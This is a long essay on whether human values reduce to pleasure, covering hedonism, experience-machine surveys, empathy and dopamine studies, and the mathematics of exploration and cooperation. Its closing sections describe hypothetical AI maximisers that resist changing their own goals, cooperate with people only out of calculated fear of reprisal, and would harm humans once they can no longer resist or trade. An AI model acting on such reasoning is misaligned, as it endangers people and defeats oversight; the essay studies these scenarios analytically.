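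The complaint is fair when applied to a bare list of values for things like vaccinations. It is weaker against full decision theory, which assigns Miriam's utilities to complete outcomes and represents her beliefs about flu separately, as probabilities. If the probability of flu changes, her choice changes, as it should. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that reinforcement learners with a model of the world already have the tools to represent such links.

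However, beliefs about causes do not capture every reason for wanting something. Maria may want her father to enjoy lunch for his own sake, or for the pleasure of seeing him enjoy it. If every outcome on the list includes both his enjoyment and her pleasure, or neither, the two motives produce the same numbers. To tell them apart, the list has to include outcomes with only one of the two, such as the lunch that he secretly hates but she thinks he enjoys.

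## Whether pleasure is the only thing people value

Psychological hedonists hold that only Maria's own pleasure, or relief from her own pain, ultimately motivates her, even when she wants her father to enjoy lunch. Evaluative hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asserted both views in the first two sentences of his best-known book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*.

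The view that pleasure is all that motivates people doesn't imply that pleasure is all that makes their lives better, or vice versa. Maria could care about her father for his own sake even if pleasure were the only thing that made her own life better. Pleasure could also be her only motive even if friendship and knowledge were good for her too.

Yudkowsky's third premise is that human felt values do not reduce to one quantity such as pleasure. This is a claim about what people value, and psychological hedonism contradicts it. An evaluative hedonist can accept the premise and add that people are often wrong about what is good for them.

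### Pleasure as the only motive

In the crudest form of psychological hedonism, people desire only their own pleasure. Joseph Butler answered this in 1729 by listing desires for other things, such as esteem and knowledge. David Hume added hunger, which is a desire for food, along with thirst and the desires for fame and revenge.

Modern defenders of the view accept that people want many things, but argue that their only basic desire is for their own pleasure. A desire is basic if a person has it regardless of what else they think its object will lead to. On this account, people want food, fame or another person's happiness only because they think it will bring them pleasure, and a soldier who dies for his comrades does so for a half-second of pleasure in self-sacrifice, or for a joyful afterlife. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being able to tell such a story is no reason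 to believe it. Defenders also argue that one motive gives a more unified explanation than many, but it would be just as unified to say that people only want to survive, or only want to improve themselves. A similar problem arises when reward functions can be constructed to fit any behaviour.

The philosopher Matthew Silverstein proposed a subtler version in 2000, in which pleasure determines how all our desires form, whether or not we think about it. This may be the best version, because it doesn't require the soldier to calculate anything. But it explains what produced human values, and a desire that pleasure formed can still be a desire for something other than pleasure.

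Most hedonists today do not rely on psychological hedonism. Chris Heathwood, in his survey *Hedonism* (2013), says that it seems to have clear counterexamples, such as wanting one's children to be happy or wanting to play a piano part just right. People usually enjoy getting these things, but that does not show that they wanted them for the sake of the enjoyment. He thinks desires about what happens after one's death are especially hard for the theory to explain, since nobody expects to be there to enjoy the result. A hedonist could reply that a man making his will enjoys the thought of his heirs' gratitude. But if he wanted only that enjoyment, a false belief that the will was valid would satisfy him just as well, and people pay lawyers to make sure their wills are valid.

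### Pleasure as the only good

Heathwood is much more sympathetic to evaluative hedonism, mostly as a theory of welfare, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. He counts falling in love, solving a problem and reading a novel as pleasures, so the theory does not imply that a good life consists only of sensory pleasures like chocolate and hot baths.

One argument concerns someone who has friendship, knowledge and achievement but is completely unmoved by them. It seems odd to insist that they benefit him. If a benefit has to appeal to the person who receives it, pleasure has an advantage over these other goods, at least if pleasure consists in liking an experience. A related argument starts from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If nothing can affect a person's welfare without affecting her experience, then perhaps only experiences can be good for her in themselves,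 and pleasures are the obvious candidates.

Both arguments support a weaker claim than hedonism. Even if achievement benefits a person only when he enjoys it, the achievement itself might still be part of what is good for him.

Hedonists therefore also need to explain why so many people think other things are good in themselves. Heathwood reports several explanations. Because art gives pleasure so reliably, people may mistake it for an end rather than a means. They may also confuse a morally admirable life with one that is good for the person living it. Roger Crisp, a leading hedonist, points to the evolutionary and other advantages of tending to believe in goods besides pleasure. For example, someone who cares about tennis for its own sake probably enjoys it more than someone who plays for the enjoyment, a pattern philosophers call the paradox of hedonism.

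The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a belief's usefulness is not evidence for or against its truth. That is right, but explaining an intuition by its usefulness can still weaken it as evidence, and Crisp's argument needs it to. However, the same explanation may also weaken the belief that pleasure is good, because that belief gives an animal an evolutionary advantage too. Utilitarians who distrust moral intuitions face the same difficulty in choosing which ones to keep.

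Hedonism has less support as a theory of what makes the world better than as a theory of what makes one person's life better. W. D. Ross compared two universes containing equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, while in the other the reverse is true. Hardly anyone thinks the two are equally good. The argument from resonance can't defend hedonism here because, as Heathwood remarks, nothing can engage a universe.

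### Pills for the joy of discovery

In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the joy itself. Yudkowsky told him that he would not take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much more fun that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said that he would therefore make sure never to take them. He predicted that the pills would change what he wanted, and he judged that change by his current values, much like the cleaning robot that would not cover its own camera.

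He supports the refusal with two arguments. The first is that if happiness were the only reason people did anything, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness as an end, rather than as a means to feeling good themselves. A psychological hedonist will deny that people care about others in this way, so the argument needs evidence about why people help one another.

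His other argument is that an effect of an act need not be the reason for it. When he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, one effect is that he feels less pain, but he may also have wanted to finish the post. People can value something both for its own sake and for what it brings. To reduce all value to happiness, one must therefore show that happiness is the only consideration in every decision, not just that it is always present or even always the most important. Yudkowsky credits this point to a paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson. The argument is sound, and it shows that the common inference from "people enjoy helping" to "people help for the enjoyment" is invalid. But it doesn't show that happiness is only one consideration among several.

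Yudkowsky concedes that he would not value a screensaver that ran in a closed room and produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. He cannot think of any lifeless object that he values as an end, and everything he does value involves people and their experiences in some way. Full value, for him, seems to require both a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it. He is therefore content with neither the screensaver, which nobody experiences, nor the pill, which gives him the joy without a discovery.

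Yudkowsky is closer to Heathwood than the title of his essay suggests, since both treat some experience as necessary. They disagree about whether it is sufficient. G. E. Moore did not think experience was even necessary. He held that a beautiful world nobody ever contemplates is better than a world that is one heap of filth, though Sidgwick disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, people value fewer things than Moore thought, but they value more than pleasure. Yudkowsky would object to people falling in love with mindless simulated partners even if they never found out, and he cares whether people reached their happiness by their own efforts or because someone was secretly steering them.

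### The experience machine

Yudkowsky's pills are a relative of the most famous argument against hedonism. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Others can plug in too, so nobody needs you outside. In a version from 1989 you enter for life. The argument that people usually draw from the case has five steps:

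1. If only the felt quality of our experiences mattered to us, we would choose the machine whenever it offered better experiences than our actual lives.
2. Most people would refuse it.
3. They would refuse because something besides experience matters to them, and not because they misunderstood the offer or were biased against it.
4. So something besides experience matters to most people.
5. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that it really is good, so evaluative hedonism is false.

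Step 4 is a problem for psychological hedonism, but evaluative hedonism is not challenged until step 5. Nozick argued that the machine leaves out three things people want. They want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and nobody who floats in a tank for years is brave or kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not make. He offers another case to those who think only experiences matter. Few parents would want their child to have a very satisfying life in which his friends only pretended to admire his work and his spouse was secretly unfaithful, even if he never found out.

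Nozick has another argument that doesn't involve the experience machine. In one life, happiness over four periods runs 2, 4, 6, 8, and in another it runs 8, 6, 4, 2. Both total 20, yet most people would prefer the life that improves, and would give up a little total happiness to have it. Happiness may still be all that matters to them, but if Nozick is right, they don't simply add it up. A discounted sum of the kind used in reinforcement learning matches this preference even less well than a plain sum. If each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the improving life scores about 16.3 and the declining one about 18.1.

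### What people choose

For decades philosophers took premise 2 for granted and hardly examined premise 3. Dan Weijers, who tested both, lists 28 writers who treated the machine as a decisive refutation. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand. Of the 79 students, 66 preferred reality, which supported premise 2, at least among these students.

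Their reasons gave less support to premise 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked them to set aside. Philosophers also reject parts of the story. Ben Bramble, a hedonist, argued that a machine could not supply the pleasures of love and friendship because artificial intelligence was too primitive, although Nozick had stipulated that the machine would supply them.

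The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they already had. In a study published in 2010, he reversed the choice by asking American students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now leave. Some read that in reality they were inmates of a maximum-security prison, and others that they were millionaires in Monaco. In another version, they learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew.

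Weijers thought this only shifted the attachment to life in the machine, and wrote a scenario about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. Participants say which life would be best for him from now on. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and presented it to 81 people recruited online.

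| Choice | Study | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the machine or stay in reality | Weijers | 84% |
| The same choice, in a shorter text | Hindriks and Douven | 71% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for prison | De Brigard, 2010 | 13% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for Monaco | De Brigard, 2010 | 50% |
| Stay in the machine or leave for an unfamiliar life | De Brigard, 2010 | 41% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 45% |
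| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 13 per cent chose reality when the choice was reversed, which makes the effect of the reversal look larger than it was. That figure comes from the version in which choosing reality meant going to prison, where only 3 of 24 students chose it. A person can value reality a good deal and still not want to go to prison for it.

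A rough model helps to compare the rows. Suppose that a participant gives weight r to living in reality, s to staying where she is, and p to the extra pleasure the machine offers. She refuses Nozick's machine if

r + s > p

If she is already in the machine, staying put counts on the other side, so she leaves only if

r > p + s

In De Brigard's version with the unfamiliar life, neither option is described as more pleasant, so pleasure should carry roughly no weight and the choice is between reality and staying put. Apparently many people give some weight to each. Forty-one per cent left, and they would have had little reason to, except curiosity, if reality didn't matter to them. But everyone who cared about reality should have left if staying put had no weight. In Rowland's version of Boris, extra pleasure and staying put should both carry almost no weight, and people choose reality by a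 large margin.

De Brigard's results therefore show that people's refusals to enter Nozick's machine exaggerate how much they care about reality, but they don't show that people are indifferent to it. Weijers estimates this exaggeration more cleanly. In an earlier round of his experiments, 48 per cent of participants thought that a stranger should enter the machine, compared with 60 per cent when they also read that the stranger had already spent half his life in one. The difference was modest and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

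Attachment to one's present life may not be a bias. Leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, and the philosopher Basil Smith has argued that a rational wish to keep these relationships could explain De Brigard's results. *Experience machine experiments* describes a newer survey designed to test this. If Smith is right, the participants who stayed were loyal to friends and family, simulated or not, which a psychological hedonist would not predict. Even a simple dislike of change leads people to turn down pleasure. The hedonist's remaining reply is that people refuse to plug in to avoid the distress that the thought of it causes them. This is probably true of some people, but nobody has shown that it explains most refusals.

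De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still regards status quo bias and risk aversion as serious alternatives to Nozick's explanation, and adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But people in Second Life meet real people, so they still have some of what Nozick thought the experience machine left out.

Rowland's result also has weaknesses. He gave participants no option to answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should say when the pleasures are equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a severe flaw. But Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that the choice made no difference, which answers most of this objection. A harder problem is that participants could choose reality without giving up any pleasure, so someone who thinks hedonism is very probably true,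 but not certain, should still choose reality in case it matters. The study shows that most people value reality to some degree, but it cannot show how much.

When the machine made Boris happier, a small majority chose it for him. Rowland interprets this to mean that many people value reality but value pleasure more. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of their participants would accept the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them the pleasure without the illusion. Such a pill leaves the person in touch with the world, though her feelings no longer fit what happens in it. This makes it more like Stock's pills than Nozick's machine is. If these results are typical, Yudkowsky's refusal was a minority choice.

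Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, presented several versions of the thought experiment to philosophers and found their answers only slightly more consistent than other people's. Among those who preferred reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misread the story or added details to it.

This is fairly strong evidence against psychological hedonism, because the theory is about everyone and is refuted if some people knowingly give up pleasure. Step 5 has weaker support. Weijers concludes that his version of the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states make a life good. Hedonists can also say that people who call Boris's real life better are judging it more admirable or more useful to others, not better for him. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, suggests that the case may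 also count against the main rival theory, that a good life consists in getting what one wants. That theory implies that someone who really wanted to plug in would be better off in the tank, which most people would deny.

### Helping when it is easy to leave

Yudkowsky's argument from caring about others needs evidence that people care about others for the others' sake. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades looking for it. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 female students watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks and finding them very hard to bear. The experimenters told half of the women that they could leave after the second of ten rounds. The other half expected to watch all ten. To vary the women's sympathy for Elaine, the experimenters showed each of them a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests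 and values were either much like her own or quite different. They then asked each woman whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

If people help only to end their own distress at the sight of suffering, they should leave when leaving is easy. The women who thought Elaine was unlike them fit this prediction, with 64 per cent offering to take her place when they had to keep watching and 18 per cent when they could leave. Among those who thought she was like them, 82 per cent offered when they had to keep watching and 91 per cent when they could leave. Each group had only eleven women, so the last two figures differ by one person.

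Psychological hedonists have several replies. A woman who leaves the room will still remember Elaine, so leaving may not end her distress. She may also expect to feel guilty if she leaves. Robert Cialdini and colleagues suggested in 1987 that sympathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. In their experiment, sympathetic participants helped less if they believed that a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing. Others proposed that people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's relief.

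These replies were reasonable, but Batson and others tested them one at a time, and several led to predictions that turned out wrong. Batson found that sympathetic people still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up soon, when they had a good excuse for not helping, and when they would never hear how the victim got on. In 2009 another group told participants that a training technique would wipe the episode from their memory, and the sympathetic ones still helped. Cialdini raised a different doubt, that people who feel close to a victim partly identify with her and so are not helping someone wholly separate from themselves.

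Sober and Wilson, whose point about sole reasons Yudkowsky borrowed, thought that experiments of this type could not settle the matter, because someone can always propose another selfish pleasure. Someone can, but a theory that needs a new unobserved pleasure after each failed prediction no longer explains the behaviour. The women who were ready to take Elaine's shocks probably wanted her to suffer less.

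The women still wanted Elaine to be relieved of pain. The experiments therefore count against the view that people seek only their own pleasure, but not against the view that pleasure, one's own or someone else's, is all that anyone ultimately wants. They don't count against evaluative hedonism either, and evaluative hedonists who are utilitarians would applaud the women for helping.

### Wanting without liking

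In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. Journalists and scientists came to speak of a pleasure centre, and the one thing hedonism says people value seemed to have a location in the brain. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave a patient a button that stimulated his brain in the same way. The man pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the doctors disconnected him. Heath reported that the man was enjoying himself. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has since argued that such accounts are clearer evidence of an urge to press the button than of pleasure in the results.

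Berridge's case rests on measuring liking separately from seeking. Luke Muehlhauser collects much of the evidence in his 2011 forum post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*. Rats and human infants both lick their lips at sugar water and gape at bitter water. These expressions change in the same way as people's reports of pleasure. For example, the response to sweet tastes is stronger when the animal is hungry. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food but show no more liking when they get it. In people, the amount of dopamine a drug releases correlates with how much they say they want more of the drug, but not with how much they say they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as people without the disease.

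Rats gape in disgust at a solution saltier than seawater, but lick their lips at it when their bodies lack salt. Muehlhauser cites a 2009 study by Tindell and colleagues, which recorded the brain activity associated with wanting in rats that were short of salt for the first time. The rats wanted the solution although they had never enjoyed it. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge showed the same thing in behaviour. They taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of the solution, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. After drugs had made them short of salt, the rats approached and nibbled the lever the next time it appeared, before they had tasted the salt again.

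The update rule for learned values cannot produce this change by itself. If each squirt counts as a reward of −1, the lever's learned value approaches −1 and stays there until the rat has a better experience. The rats went from aversion to wanting without such an experience, so the brain must combine what it has learned with the present state of the body.

The salt results are weaker evidence against psychological hedonism than Muehlhauser suggests. The rats wanted something they had never liked, but they would have liked it this time, so a hedonist can say that some inborn mechanism predicted the pleasure. The mice with extra dopamine are harder for a hedonist to explain. Their motivation rose while their liking stayed the same, so the strength of a motive does not depend only on how much pleasure it leads to.

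But wanting in Berridge's sense is an urge, and people do not always value what they have an urge for. An addict may crave a drug, get little pleasure from it and wish the craving would go away. Evaluative hedonists can say that he seeks something that is not good for him. Philosophers who base desire on reward rather than on liking can also accept all of Berridge's evidence.

The evidence also doesn't show that people have many values. One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that people who refuse the machine might just want dopamine as well as pleasure, so a better machine would stimulate both systems. But two or three brain signals are still a very short list, and Muehlhauser's examples of visiting Costa Rica and helping loved ones succeed don't follow from it. He also reports that signals for liking, wanting and learning can travel through the same neurons in the ventral pallidum, which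 may be why people easily mistake them for one thing.

### Happiness from moment to moment

If pleasure simply registered reward, people should feel happier the more they receive. Robb Rutledge and colleagues tested this in 2014. Their participants chose repeatedly between a sure sum of money and a gamble, and every few rounds they rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers first studied 26 people in a brain scanner and then more than 18,000 who played a similar game on their phones. The total a person had won so far did not explain the ratings. A formula of this form did:

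happiness = baseline + a × sure rewards + b × expected winnings + c × prediction errors

All three quantities refer to recent rounds, and older rounds count for less. With made-up weights of 0.4 for b and 0.6 for c, someone who wins £2 on a gamble with an even chance of £2 or nothing had expected £1, so the prediction error is 1 and her happiness rises by 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If the chance of winning had been 90 per cent, she would have expected £1.80. The prediction error would then be 0.2, and her happiness would rise by only 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, even though she won the same £2.

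This separates pleasure from reward in the sense of what a learner receives, but happiness still depends on money through what people expected to win. In 2020 Bastien Blain and Rutledge tested whether it depends on the size of the prize at all. Their participants had to learn which of two options was more likely to win, while the number of points at stake varied independently and was shown before each choice. If a player thinks her option has a 30 per cent chance and it wins, the win is surprising by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, whatever the stake. Measured in points, the surprise is 0.7 × 80 = 56 if 80 points were at stake, and 14 if there were only 20. Players took account of the stakes when choosing, but their happiness followed the surprise about winning, which helped them learn about the options, and not the number of points, which didn't. This fits theories that treat fun as a signal of learning.

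A player who weighed the stakes was thus pursuing something that made no measurable difference to how happy she felt when she got it. That is a problem for psychological hedonists who think people aim at the pleasure of the next moment, though they can reply that she wanted the points for what they would buy later. Evaluative hedonists can treat the finding as information about where to find what is good. Extending it from a short game to a whole life would be risky. If it does extend that far, a machine that gave its users only successes they expected would soon stop making them happy, and they would need the option Nozick added in 1989, a random device that lets them programme some uncertainty into their experiences.

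## Whether an ideal agent would feel boredom or sympathy

People seem to enjoy a success less once they expect it, which gives them a reason to look for something new. Any agent that wants to do well has another reason to look, because something new may be better than what it already has. Yudkowsky's second premise is that an agent with a simple goal would not acquire human felt values as means to that goal. Whether this is true depends partly on how closely the second reason can resemble human boredom. Sympathy raises a similar problem, since an agent may help others because it cares about them or because they can return the favour.

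### A taste for novelty

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of human qualities. He thinks the future would lose most of its value if any one of them were lost.

He describes boredom as selective. People would not want to get bored with breathing, which hardly varies but keeps everything else going, or with thinking, which is one activity but takes endless forms. Things like games and works of art fall between these extremes, and people want a steady supply of novelty in them. He counts something as novel if it contains something one can learn but has not yet learned. Playing the same level of a video game for ever is therefore boring, even if the pixels are a slightly different colour each time.

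Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but Yudkowsky holds that people now want novelty for its own sake. His paperclip maximiser explores differently. It always uses the best method it has found so far, and as the search for better methods brings smaller gains, it shifts resources from searching to making paperclips.

### When a new game is worth trying

A small example shows why an efficient agent would behave this way. Maria knows a game that gives a reward of 6 each round. A new game has a 0.1 probability of giving 8 every round, and otherwise it always gives 0. Playing it once reveals which. If N rounds remain, staying with the known game gives a total reward of 6N.

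If she tries the new game, she can expect 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from the first round. After that she plays the new game if it pays 8 and returns to the old one if it doesn't, so each later round brings 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2 on average. In total, trying the new game brings

0.8 + 6.2 × (N − 1) = 6.2N − 5.4

This is more than 6N only if 0.2N is more than 5.4, so more than 27 rounds must remain. With ten rounds left, she would lose 3.4 on average by trying it.

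Now suppose she has a thousand rounds and a large arcade of new games, each with the same odds. She should try new games until she finds one that pays 8. This takes ten attempts on average, and the chance that she is still looking after 44 is less than 1 per cent. She then plays the winning game for the remaining rounds, because no other game can pay more. If she cares only about payoffs, playing the same game more than 900 times does not make her worse off.

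Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use a larger version of this example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, never trying the same recipe twice, until further improvements became negligible. It would then turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

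### Payoffs that drift

Maria's search ends because the payoffs are fixed. If payoffs change, an agent may have to start searching again at any time. *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs* (Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one option that always pays 1 and another that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 every round, with equal probability. The second option's expected payoff stays at 0, but the longer an agent ignores it, the further its actual payoff may have moved.

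After two rounds, the chance that the second option yields more than 1 is 25 per cent. It rises to 38 per cent after ten rounds and 46 per cent after a hundred. The agent loses 1 on average by checking, because it gives up a certain 1 for an option that averages 0. In return, it can switch if the option has become better. After two rounds, being able to switch adds an average of only 0.25 in the following round. After a hundred rounds it adds about 3.5, which more than makes up for the loss in that one round. An efficient maximiser in such a world would keep going back to options it had neglected, as long as it had time to use what it found.

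This supports Tim Tyler, who objected to Yudkowsky's account in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom*. Tyler argued that any efficient searcher avoids sampling the same region repeatedly, and that this is the main way boredom shows in behaviour. He thinks Yudkowsky's maximiser stops exploring only because the example gives it a space it can exhaust. He has also pointed out that some tasks, such as spreading through a galaxy, need such large-scale experiments that exploring them would take a very long time.

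Tyler is right that an efficient agent won't necessarily settle into a routine soon. But a search can last very long and still use few of the agent's resources. The cheesecake eater explores for a million years but uses only a billionth of its galaxies to do so. Nobody knows whether an agent could ever finish working out the best way to make paperclips. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with few pieces, so a program whose only goal is to win such endings has nothing left to discover about them. But most problems are much larger, and rivals can keep changing the payoffs.

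An agent can also explore without anything like boredom. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Soares distinguishes three things that people confuse: curiosity as something they enjoy and value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviour that helps an agent learn about the world. Tyler's argument shows that many agents need the behaviour, but they could also get it by calculating the likely value of a piece of information. One of Soares's readers describes an extreme case, a large fleet of robots that pool their experience. Each robot could commit itself to a single theory of the world and act on it until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, while the fleet learned from the results. The fleet would explore very well, even though each robot would look like the opposite of curious.

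### What boredom measures

Psychologists have proposed that human boredom works rather like Tyler's. Every activity has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best thing one could be doing instead. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that boredom registers part of this cost, namely the value of exploring. In their account,

value of an act = expected reward + value of information

where the value of information is the extra reward that the agent can expect later because of what it learns. In Maria's example, the new game has an expected reward of 0.8 and its information is worth 0.2 for each round that comes after. With 28 rounds left, the sum is 0.8 + 5.4 = 6.2, which beats the 6 she can get from the old game.

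*Effort and boredom shape our experience of time* (Wolff et al., 2024) similarly describes boredom as a signal that an activity is not rewarding enough. On such accounts, a task becomes boring when a person has mastered it or when it is too hard to learn from, because in both cases it offers too little reward.

Agrawal and colleagues draw on experiments that Geana and colleagues published in 2016. Participants had to predict the next number in a series of numbers between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average that participants could learn. In another, all numbers were equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In a third, the experimenters told participants the number before they answered. When participants could switch freely between versions, they spent the most time on the one with a pattern to learn, although they could earn the highest reward in the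 one where they were told the answers.

This result fits the idea that people will pay for information, but fits less well with the idea that they calculate its value. Knowing the average of some numbers in a laboratory was presumably no use to anyone afterwards, so a pure reward maximiser would have taken the easy money. Either people value learning for its own sake, as Yudkowsky thinks, or they have a general habit of seeking information because it is usually useful.

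Another of the experiments supports the same conclusion. Participants who knew that an interesting task was coming next found their present one more boring, even though they could not switch early. If boredom is a signal to move on, they could not act on it. But people do take usefulness into account when they explore. Wilson and colleagues found in 2014 that people explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn.

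Robin Hanson, an economist who then blogged alongside Yudkowsky, doubted that people want novelty as much as Yudkowsky says, and asked whether Yudkowsky was describing the human concept of boring or just his own. Hanson wrote that plenty of people are happy to win in the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money, status and sex. He added that if they want a new car every year, they want it for status rather than to learn anything from it. Someone replied that these people probably don't eat the same food every day or see the same film every time they go to the cinema, and that their lives look repetitive only from a distance.

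The reply is fair, but it can go too far. Another reader said he could watch *King Kong* over and over because he noticed something new each time. If that counts as novelty, nearly any pastime would. Hanson is probably right that people differ a good deal in how much novelty they want, and that some of what they want is for show. If he is also right about status, some human novelty-seeking is a means to an end that a paperclip maximiser does not have. His objection suggests that the value humans place on novelty is less universal than Yudkowsky supposes, but it doesn't show that an ideal agent would share it.

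### Boredom as a means and as an end

Boredom that serves a goal and boredom that is an end in itself can produce the same behaviour for a long time. The difference appears if Maria also values novelty for itself, and gets an extra 8 for every round she spends on a game she has never played. A new game is then worth 0.8 + 8 = 8.8 to her in the round she tries it, more than the 8 she can get from the best game she knows. She therefore keeps trying new games after she has found the best one, and even in the last round, when she can no longer use what she learns. Without the extra 8, she would stop trying new games once she had found the best one, and she would not try one in the last round.

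If payoffs are fixed, the two futures diverge once the best option is known, and almost all of the time may come after that. If payoffs change over time, both agents keep exploring, but the one without a taste for novelty explores only what is relevant to its goal, so it might study metals for ever and never write a song. It could also leave the searching to machines that aren't conscious. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game for ever while unconscious machines look for a better one. Their civilisation would keep making discoveries, but none of its citizens would be interested in them.

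The extra 8 also depends on a definition of what counts as a new game. If a change of colour is enough, Maria will be content to play the same level in endlessly different colours. A definition based on learning, such as Schmidhuber's theory that interest follows progress in compressing what one observes, would exclude this. A designer who wanted a machine to share human boredom would have to get both the definition and the size of the bonus right.

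So far the agent has been able to work out the value of information from the start, but most agents can't. One reader of *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* objected that although a superintelligence could plan its way into curious behaviour, it first has to become superintelligent, and a built-in drive to explore is a very effective way for a learner to improve. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI may end up with some useful strategies among its terminal values, as people did, but they write that a clever enough AI might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation.

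That would happen only if the AI did not value its curiosity. The same text describes an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become an AI that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. An AI that cared about discovery for its own sake would have the same kind of reason to keep caring about it. The second premise is therefore strong for an agent that starts with a simple goal and can calculate the best means to it, but much weaker for one that starts as a limited learner and may acquire new ends as it learns.

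### Feeling what others feel

*Sympathetic Minds* begins by distinguishing empathy from sympathy. Yudkowsky uses "empathy" to mean predicting other people by putting our own brains into a state similar to theirs. A brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, but our own brains work much like everyone else's, which makes this kind of prediction possible. A person who sympathizes also hurts when she sees someone else hurt and smiles when she sees him smile.

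Yudkowsky connects both to mirror neurons, which are active when an animal performs an action and also when it sees another perform it. He suggests that sympathy was then a short evolutionary step from empathy. Sympathy may first have been useful among close relatives, and then among allies who exchanged favours. This evolutionary account is speculative, but the distinction between empathy and sympathy doesn't depend on it. When a reader remarked that the paperclip maximiser sounded like a human sociopath, Yudkowsky proposed that sociopaths have empathy but lack sympathy, which would mean that even a human brain can predict people without caring about them.

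A maximiser that is not yet powerful enough to get its way still has to deal with people. It can study how they react and do things that make them like it, such as smiling. Whether it would treat them well depends on what they can do in return.

### When helping pays

Suppose two neighbours can each help the other once a round. Helping lowers the helper's utility by 1 and raises the other's by 3. After each round, they meet again with probability p. One neighbour follows a rule called Tit for Tat. He helps in the first round and then copies what the other neighbour did in the previous round.

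If she always helps, she gains 3 − 1 = 2 a round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − p), so her expected total is 2/(1 − p). If she never helps, she gains 3 in the first round and nothing after that. Helping is better for her if

2/(1 − p) > 3

which is true whenever p is greater than 1/3. If helping costs her c and his help is worth b to her, the general condition is

p × b > c

The condition does not include her feelings about him, so it also holds for a paperclip maximiser if b and c are numbers of paperclips. Such an agent could keep a treaty for years out of what Yudkowsky calls "calculated fear of reprisal". He thinks it might cooperate even in a one-off encounter if it believed its partner could predict its decision. He adds that unsympathetic aliens might evolve an instinct to keep their promises.

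Readers of Soares's post similarly argued that a mind may find it useful to act kindly in some situations without valuing kindness. People already wonder whether someone is helping them to be nice or to get a favour in return.

### Those who cannot repay

Since p is a probability, it can't be greater than 1, so the prospect of being helped in return never makes helping worthwhile if b is smaller than c. If an agent gives up 1 to help a neighbour who can return only 0.5, helping isn't worthwhile even if they are certain to meet again. Infants, animals and the dying often can't return as much as their helpers give up, at least when the helpers are strangers.

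An agent can also lose something by merely leaving someone alone. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes and replies to, Yudkowsky says that a paperclip maximiser need not hate you to harm you. You are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, so each day it leaves you alive, it goes without those paperclips. It may accept that loss while people can fight back or offer something useful in trade, but it no longer has those reasons to spare them once they can do neither.

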